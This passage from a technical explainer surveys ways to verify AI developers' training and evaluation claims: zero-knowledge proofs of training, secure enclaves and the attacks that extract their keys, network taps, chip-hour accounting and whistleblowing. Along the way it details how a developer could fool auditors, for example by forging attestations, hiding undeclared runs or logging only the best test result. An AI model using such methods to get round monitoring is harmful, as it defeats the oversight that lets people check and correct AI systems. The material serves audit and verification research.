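None of the three lines restricts where D came from. A developer could train one model on a forbidden book, have it write a million pages imitating the book, and train a second model on those pages. The developer's proof for the second model would be valid, and D would not contain the book. If the training data belongs to someone else, such as a bank, the owner could publish a commitment to the records it has authorised. The developer could then prove that every training example is one of those records, though the auditor would have to trust the owner's list.

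The relation also leaves open how many other models the developer trained and whether customers are using the one behind c_W.

### Turning training into equations

Proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers and equations made of additions and multiplications. Training also needs fractions and division, so the developer multiplies every number by a fixed factor, rounds it, and expresses each operation as equations. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe a system called ZkAudit that handles division as follows. To prove that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer supplies b and a remainder r that satisfy

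```
2a + c = 2c·b + r      with  0 ≤ r < 2c
```

For 7 divided by 2, the equation becomes 16 = 4b + r. The only solution is b = 4 and r = 0, so 3.5 rounds to 4. A small learning rate makes many updates tiny, and always rounding towards zero would erase them. Rounding to the nearest number improved accuracy by up to 11% in the ZkAudit tests.

If a programmer forgot the limit on r, the developer could choose b = 0 and r = 16 and "prove" that 7 divided by 2 is 0. Flawed proof systems have accepted false statements before, because of missing conditions like this one or mistakes in generating the random challenges. The mathematics guarantees only that the equations hold, so the auditor still has to confirm that they describe the intended training.

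The auditor checks the equations together rather than one by one. In a common approach, the developer encodes its secret values in polynomials, commits to the polynomials, and then has to give their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the random point comes from about 10⁷⁶ possibilities, a false polynomial has almost no chance of passing.

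ZkAudit applies this to a whole training run:

1. The developer commits to each training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order of training.
3. The developer trains the model and produces a proof for each batch.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted works. The developer returns the answer with a proof that it ran the function on the committed data. This is much more useful than an inclusion proof because the answer covers the whole committed dataset. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulated data. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture.

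### Measured costs

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) covers logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) moves to an image network with 10 million weights. Its system, Kaizen, combines the proofs of successive training steps, so the final proof stays at 1.63 MB however long the run is. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead combines proofs across layers and training steps without following their order.

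Proofs for language models have mostly covered fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving this kind of training takes about a tenth as many equations as proving an update to all the weights.

| System | What it trained | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
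| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | Under 10 minutes, plus nearly an hour of preparation | Under 30 seconds, plus a few seconds for the preparation |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, an image network with 3.5 million weights | 48 to 328 seconds per step on one image, depending on precision | 10 milliseconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step on 16 images | 130 milliseconds |
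| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small add-ons to a language model | 17 or 31 seconds per step, depending on the add-on's size | 181 milliseconds for the final proof |

The last three systems require almost no work from the auditor but substantial work from the developer. At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps one after another would take 104 days, even for a model thousands of times smaller than today's large language models. Costs are more manageable for small models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate from cloud prices that an audit could cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

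Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, concluded that nobody had demonstrated a proof system that scales to large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times. Shavit had also judged such proofs too inefficient for long training runs on models with billions of weights. Baker and colleagues later estimated the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training.

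*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving how the model performs on test text that the auditor chooses after the developer commits to the weights. It reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, although these figures are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT doesn't prove how the developer trained the model, so a model trained on a forbidden book could pass.

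### A proposal for frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the pessimistic estimates apply to existing methods rather than to zero-knowledge proofs in general. Earlier systems proved every operation in a simplified whole-number version of training. The new design keeps the usual number formats and proves only a sample of operations, which the auditor selects afterwards.

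Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to a secret specification, the dataset and the starting weights:

```
H( H(specification) || root(dataset) || root(starting weights) )
```

The specification lists every operation in a training step, including the order of additions. During the run, the developer's GPUs compute Merkle roots over intermediate results in each layer and link them in a hash chain. A device on the network cables separately hashes the traffic between machines, which gives the auditor a record that the developer didn't write.

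When the auditor selects a step, the developer loads the saved weights and repeats it on its own GPUs. It then passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a checking program and produces a proof of that program's result. The checking program does two things:

- It compares the supplied numbers with the Merkle roots and, where data crossed the network, with the traffic hashes.
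- It recomputes randomly chosen entries in the large tables of numbers that each layer produces, following the GPU's exact rounding rules.

If at least 1% of a table's entries are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 4,605 entries misses every error is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that a proof using this sampling takes about 82,000 times less work than one that checks every entry.

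Most of the projected costs for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion weights, are estimates:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time to make results exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Extra training time to hash intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimated for an optimised program |
| Proof of one full training step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about $14,000 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
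| Mixed checks over 100,000 steps | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Calculated for a chosen mix of 10,610 checks, ten of them on full steps |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast |

The reply to the 500,000-fold estimate is plausible, because spot checks avoid most of the work. But nobody has shown that the central component works. Kaizen can prove the backward pass, the part of training that computes the gradients, in whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no such proof in a GPU's native number format, even for a language model with one million weights. They call producing one their highest-risk milestone, and a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the protocol.

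As with re-execution, checking a random sample of steps would probably miss a single false one. The basic design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The proposal is a credible research plan, but many leading models are mixture-of-experts models, so an auditor couldn't request this kind of proof today.

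### When a chip vouches for the program

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a processor with encrypted memory. The rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators, should be unable to read or change what happens inside. Attestation is the process by which the chip tells outsiders which program the enclave contains. For a training run, it could work like this:

1. The chip hashes the training program as it loads the program into the enclave.
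2. The program hashes the data it reads and the weights it produces.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old statement.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a key that should never leave it.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the program's hash with that of code the auditor has reviewed.

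The same process could protect an evaluation record. If the scoring program in the enclave counts 700 refusals and includes that number in the signed message, the developer can't log 940 with a matching signature. A hash tree can't offer that protection. Even with the enclave, though, the developer could still withhold the signed messages from unfavourable runs.

The auditor now has to trust the chip maker to have designed the isolation correctly and protected its signing keys. The measured code also has to do what the auditor thinks it does. A program that downloads extra training text from the developer's server without hashing it would still receive a valid attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trusted computer can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. Similarly, it could show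 that a file came from the developer's archive, but not that the archive's description of the file is true.

In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) describe AICert, a prototype they built that uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) to tie the code and data of a fine-tuning run to the resulting weights. A TPM is a security component that records hashes of a computer's software from startup. Aguirre and Millet say that AICert doesn't yet detect poisoned data or models, so they claim too much when they write that a verifier could confirm that the run added no backdoors. The prototype showed that the approach works with GPUs and existing software, but it ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it.

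### The developer owns the machine

Cloud customers use enclaves to protect their programs from software and administrators they don't trust. In a self-run audit, the untrusted party is the developer, who may control physical access to the servers and have months to experiment on the processor.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, extracted secrets from enclaves by attaching a device to the machine's memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail recovered a complete certification key from TDX, Intel's system for isolating virtual machines. A developer with such a key could forge attestations for programs that never ran in an enclave, and they would pass the auditor's signature check. TEE.fail also bypassed a protection in SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent system.

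*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes another attack that needs only software. The attack extracted the root secret behind the attestation key on EPYC Milan, a generation of AMD server processors. A locked server room would not be enough to protect machines with this flaw.

AMD has responded to the memory attacks with mitigations for only some of the weaknesses. *TEE Anchor* traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, and concludes that fixing the cause requires changing the hardware. It considers machines in closely guarded cloud data centres safer than others in the meantime, because an attacker has to install the device in person.

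That helps a small company that rents its machines from a cloud provider, but not an auditor if the developer owns the data centre, because the guards then work for the developer. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure outsiders that a protected machine is running in a particular data centre. The auditor would then have to trust that data centre's operator as well as the chip maker, so the operator should be independent of the developer.

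### Counters that never go back

Much simpler hardware can prevent a split view of the log. A trusted counter is a small device with a signing key and a number that can only increase. Whenever the developer issues a root, the device adds one to the number and signs it together with the root:

```
sign(4, root A)
sign(5, root B)
sign(6, root C)
```

To show another auditor a different history, the developer would need a signature pairing the number 5 with a different root. The device has already used 5, so it won't produce that signature. The auditor can also send a random number and ask for a signed statement of the counter's latest value, which would expose an attempt to restore an older log.

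Attested append-only memory extends this idea. The device stores a list of hashes, adds new ones only at the end, and signs the entry at any position on request. The auditor can then ask the device for the fifth root instead of relying on the developer's server to have kept it.

As with blockchain accounts, all auditors have to agree on one device before logging starts, and they have to trust it to resist physical attacks. Even then, the device signs any hash it receives, including the root hash of a false record.

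### Combining attestation with public logs

Atlas, a framework for machine-learning pipelines, combines trusted hardware with transparency logs. Attestation shows which program produced a record, and the log exposes any later change or removal. But a training run on machines outside the pipeline would produce neither an attestation nor a log entry.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a lighter system that needs no special hardware. Publishers sign their models and record the signatures in Sigstore's public log, which lets users check that they downloaded the same version as everyone else. Commitments to the training data would let a publisher prove that the committed dataset contains or lacks a particular item, though the publisher would still choose which data to commit to.

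### Proofs and hardware compared

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor assumes | The cryptography is sound, and the equations describe the intended training | The chip maker protected the keys, the reviewed code is correct, and nobody has broken into the chip |
| Cost | Minutes per step for a network with 10 million weights; only estimates exist for frontier models | Much lower, because the chip runs the program without proving each operation, but the developer needs suitable processors and a guarded site |
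| What the auditor learns | The stated algorithm turns the committed data into the committed weights | A chip with a valid key signed a statement that the reviewed code processed the hashed data and produced the hashed weights |
| What remains open | Where the data came from, what other runs took place, and which model is in use | The same, plus whether someone extracted the key |

The preferred approach depends partly on whom the auditor already distrusts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that secure chips are a poor basis for agreements between rival states because a few companies control the designs. They estimate that chips built for verification would take six to ten years to deploy. A private auditor, however, may be willing to trust Intel or AMD but not the developer.

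For a large run today, an auditor could require the training to take place on attested machines in a data centre the developer doesn't control, and re-execute a few randomly chosen segments elsewhere. A developer with a stolen attestation key could still sign false statements about the run, but any false segment in the sample would also have to pass re-execution.

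## What evidence must come from outside the developer?

Attested machines and re-executed segments can only test the run that the developer has declared. They can't reveal a second training run or an evaluation that the developer never logged.

No test can distinguish a true log from an invented one if the developer sends the same messages in both cases. An electricity meter provides independent evidence because its reading depends on what the chips did, regardless of what the developer wrote. An employee's memory or a supplier's delivery note can also provide such evidence. Each of these sources can contradict some false records, but they can fail in different ways.

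### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the auditor's work into four subgoals. They write about agreements between states, and they cover only work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. The same division applies to a single developer:

| Subgoal | What the auditor has to establish | What it would catch |
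|---|---|---|
| 1A | The declared training and outputs happened as described | A false list of batches between two checkpoints |
| 1B | The declared models, data and code follow the rules | An honest log of training on forbidden data |
| 2A | Known data centres did no large undeclared work | A second training run that the developer left out |
| 2B | No hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips exist | A run on machines that the auditor has never heard of |

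If all four subgoals are met, every large use of computing follows the rules. Re-execution, memorisation tests and proofs of training help with subgoal 1A, and safety tests help with 1B. None of them helps much with 2A or 2B.

A developer that wants to cheat will do so on the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance for the weakest subgoal. An auditor who raises the chance of catching a forged batch from 90% to 99% gains little if the developer can instead hide an undeclared run on the same chips with only a 10% chance of being caught.

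Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect a developer could get around the first three, which are technical, until research on them advances substantially. The last three rely on people and need less preparation.

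### Hashes stored on the chips

In an earlier plan by Shavit, the chips would produce the evidence. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work and hash the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The chip would store the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server that the auditor trusts. For every hash, the developer would have to supply a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights. An undeclared run would leave hashes that no declared run explains.

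Because the developer could tamper with the chips it holds, inspectors would examine a random sample, comparing serial numbers, reading the stored hashes and looking for physical damage. They would also need sales records from the chip makers, since a developer could otherwise train on chips it never declared.

If inspections take place once every T days, the number of chips to inspect follows from

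```
q = H / (a · T · C) · (1 − e^(−f·T))
s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)
```

H is the number of operations in the smallest run that the rules cover, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, C is the number of chips the developer owns, and f is the average number of hashes a chip stores per day. The result q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating hash, and s is the number of inspections needed to find such a chip with probability p.

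A training run of about 10²⁵ operations would take one H100, a common AI chip, 115,000 days, so the developer needs about 3,800 of these chips to finish in 30 days. If it owns 100,000 chips and each stores a hash every ten days on average, the chance q that a randomly inspected chip holds a hash from the run is about 3.6%. Inspecting 63 chips a month then gives a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip. This guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the permitted maximum, H, because hashes from the first half of a run would look like those from a smaller, permitted run.

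Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Shavit calculates that this example would require 771 inspections a year, but a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would require 24,300. Monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

When Shavit wrote in 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the security features this plan needs. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues. A chip maker that colluded with the developer could also build in a way to switch off the logging. These are good reasons to put the recording device outside the chip, where the auditor can choose who supplies the device.

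### Recording traffic at the cable

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. It assumes two rival states, each with excellent hackers, and a group of AI servers that can communicate with the outside only through tapped cables:

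1. The tap copies everything that enters or leaves the group and hashes it in batches. It runs no programmable software and doesn't interpret the contents, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the developer and the auditor receive the same stream. Each side stores and dates the hashes. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
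3. The developer keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which requests or files.
4. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random and sends the selection over a one-way link to an isolated facility inside the data centre.
5. The developer supplies the matching traffic. At least three computer clusters receive it, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each reassembles the files and checks them against the hashes and the manifest.
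6. Each cluster repeats the computation and looks for violations, such as the use of an unapproved model.
7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the facility, and both sides see it.

The auditor's device computes the hashes while the work is going on, whereas in an ordinary training log the developer computes them. If the developer can't supply traffic that matches a chosen hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the developer may have lied about the job or something may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. If the clusters produce different results, no result leaves the facility and the mismatch prompts an investigation.

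Suppose a developer ran a test of 1,000 requests five times and logged only the best result. The requests from the other four runs also crossed the tap, so the developer has to label them as something else, perhaps as customer requests. If the servers handled ten million requests in that period, 0.04% of the labels are false, and a sample of 3,000 has a 70% chance of including at least one false label.

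The auditor would still have to recognise a harmful test question in the sample, and such a question looks much like a request from a malicious customer. Repeating the computation would only confirm that the model gave that answer. Comparing the sample with the declared test questions would help, unless the developer had changed the wording. The network tap would also miss the test questions if the test program ran inside the group of servers.

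### What both sides still have to trust

This design requires both sides to trust a few simple parts (the fibre splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures that prevent other connections), but not each other's chips. The simplest splitter is strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope.

Each side also needs its own small computer that it trusts, but the computer doesn't have to be fast enough to run a large model. It can send the inputs to an ordinary AI chip and withhold the result the developer claimed, so that a compromised chip can't simply return that result.

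All of this depends on physical security. Guards or cameras monitor who enters the data centre and what they touch, and inspectors check that nobody has rerouted a cable. To stop the developer from dropping hashes on their way to the auditor, Cankaya suggests that the taps sign the roots of a Merkle mountain range, a type of hash tree suited to growing logs.

### Objections to the design

The most basic objection is that a tap can't record anything at a data centre the auditor doesn't know exists. The design therefore addresses subgoals 1A, 1B and 2A, but leaves 2B to chip tracking and inspections.

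Training is also harder to monitor than ordinary use. A self-contained group of a few hundred chips can answer users' requests, so little traffic crosses the tap. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, so the tapped boundary would have to enclose the entire training cluster, or the taps would have to sample very fast internal connections. Engineers are still working out whether they can do this at reasonable cost.

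A developer could try to bypass the cable by sending data through radio signals or power lines. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block this completely and aims to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, too slow for much useful work. The developer also worries about leaks, because the auditor's computers in the isolated facility handle its weights and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A dishonest device could leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the developer and auditor would agree on a maximum number of faults. The facility might fill only three server racks, which makes strict guarding more practical.

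Failed checks may also be hard to interpret, since a software bug or random hardware error can look like cheating. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its normal faults and agreeing on how to investigate failures. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the two sides should do if an investigation is inconclusive.

Many of the parts exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, and Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of Qwen3-4B in software. But nobody has yet built a hardwired version of the device that strips hidden messages from the traffic, or tested the whole system against a determined attacker.

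Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated facility. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. Assuming that each proof covers one answer, if the proofs for a random sample of that many answers all passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of all the answers were false.

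### Do the chip-hours add up?

An auditor can look for a hidden run without knowing anything about its contents, because training occupies chips. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with electricity meters on the power supply to each server, and then subtracting the chip-hours that the declared work explains:

```
unexplained = measured − declared operations / (peak rate × utilisation)
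```

The peak rate is the most operations a chip can do in an hour. Utilisation is the share of this rate that goes into the model's own calculations. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak rate of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 10 million chip-hours. If the meters record 12 million, 2 million are unexplained. At the same utilisation, a hidden run could have used those hours for up to 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth as many as the declared run.

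The answer depends heavily on the assumed utilisation:

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained | Largest hidden run, relative to the declared one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 12 million | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 10 million | 2 million | 20% |
| 50% | 8 million | 4 million | 50% |

An auditor who knows only that utilisation was between a third and a half can't distinguish an honest developer from one that trained a second model half as large. If the range were narrowed to between 39% and 41%, the limit on the hidden run would lie between 17% and 23% of the declared run, and the developer would have to explain the extra computation. Repeating part of the run on the same hardware could provide such an estimate.

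Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90% across workloads, and commonly reaches around 50% in training. They recommend a high estimate, so that a developer can't hide work by being more efficient than the auditor expects. An honest but inefficient developer would then fail, so they suggest the auditor use a figure achievable in practice and help the developer reach it.

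Even when the chip-hours match well, a developer could hide some computation. Suppose the meters had shown exactly 10 million chip-hours, and the auditor had assumed 40% utilisation when the true figure was 41%. The developer could have hidden 3.6 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than it took to train GPT-3. Fine-tuning a model on one forbidden book takes far fewer operations. Chip-hour accounting can therefore rule out a second large run but not a small addition to the declared one.

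The check also works only if the declared run is real. A developer that overstated its training by 20% would appear to account for all 12 million chip-hours. The auditor therefore has to test the declared run first, for example with the limit on skipped data that Choi and colleagues derive from the checkpoints.

The accounts give an honest developer a reason to log failed and abandoned runs, since their chip-hours would otherwise be unexplained. This helps make the log complete, whereas a hash tree can't show that no runs are missing. But a developer could bypass the meters with a hidden power cable or an unmetered generator, so inspectors would have to look for both. They could also compare the meter readings with the heat the building gives off.

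Power readings show how power use varies over time, as well as the total energy used. Different jobs produce different patterns, so the auditor can compare the measured pattern with that of the declared job. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might do the work in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern, and nobody has settled how practical that is.

The auditor can also test whether the memory has room for a hidden model. Cankaya describes filling it with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces on a short deadline. A machine storing another model in that space would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere and would answer late. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their drives takes hours. The auditor also has to rule out the missing data coming from neighbouring machines, by disconnecting them or by timing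 the answers very precisely.

### Bills, receipts and inspections

If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider already counts chip-hours to charge for them. A bill for 12 million chip-hours would contradict a log that accounts for only 10 million. The auditor should get the bills directly from the provider, because the developer could leave one out. This evidence is weaker if the provider has a financial interest in the developer, or if the developer also rents from a company it doesn't mention. A developer that owns its data centres may have no such bills.

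A data supplier could sign a receipt with the date and the hash of each collection it delivers. If the developer later listed an altered version under the same name, its hash wouldn't match the one on the receipt. A receipt for a forbidden book would also contradict a claim that the developer never had it. But a receipt doesn't prove that the developer used what was delivered, and text that the developer collected from the web has no supplier to sign a receipt. Baker and colleagues add that a supplier could be colluding with the developer.

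Large customers can keep their own logs of what they asked a model and what it answered, and submit them on request. These logs would contradict a false record of how the developer used the model, though a customer might not notice if a somewhat smaller model had produced the answers.

Financial audits can uncover spending that the declared projects don't explain. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of computing for weather simulations. A developer can forge its accounts too, but doing so involves more people, who may reveal it.

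Inspectors can check that the chips in a data centre match the sales records and that none have moved elsewhere. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms, and AI inspectors could do the same at data centres. To find an entirely hidden data centre, they would need leads from satellite images, power companies or equipment suppliers. A developer might build underground or split the training among many small sites, which would be harder to spot but would probably involve more contractors.

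### What staff can contradict

An engineer who watched the model refuse 700 of 1,000 requests needs no special equipment to contradict a record of 940 refusals. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini. Data centre staff could report an undeclared training run, and finance staff might notice unexplained purchases.

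Employees can report a false record only if they know what the developer told the auditor. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest showing them the statements that concern their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise. The developer would regularly send relevant staff to the auditor's office, and every visit would last the same amount of time so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of their visit. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance which subjects staff may discuss.

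Interviews can also reveal a false record by accident, when two employees give different accounts of the same run. But a developer could restrict the secret work to a few loyal people. Automation makes this easier by reducing the number of engineers a project needs. Rewards for whistleblowers may encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues recommend paying only when other evidence confirms the report. A copy of the original test output would be such evidence.

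### Access and penalties under the EU AI Act

Auditors can install meters or question staff only if a contract or a law gives them access. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide its technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. In some circumstances the Commission can also evaluate the model, or choose independent experts to do so, using a programming interface or the source code.

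The Act requires developers to keep this documentation up to date, but not to deposit roots or training logs with an outside party. A developer could therefore write or change a record shortly before handing it over. If the developer supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

How well this fine deters false records depends on the chance of detection, as with the deposits in *OVIG*. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine is €15 million, which may be less than a false safety record is worth to the developer. If meters, receipts and staff testimony raised that chance to 50%, the expected fine would be €150 million.
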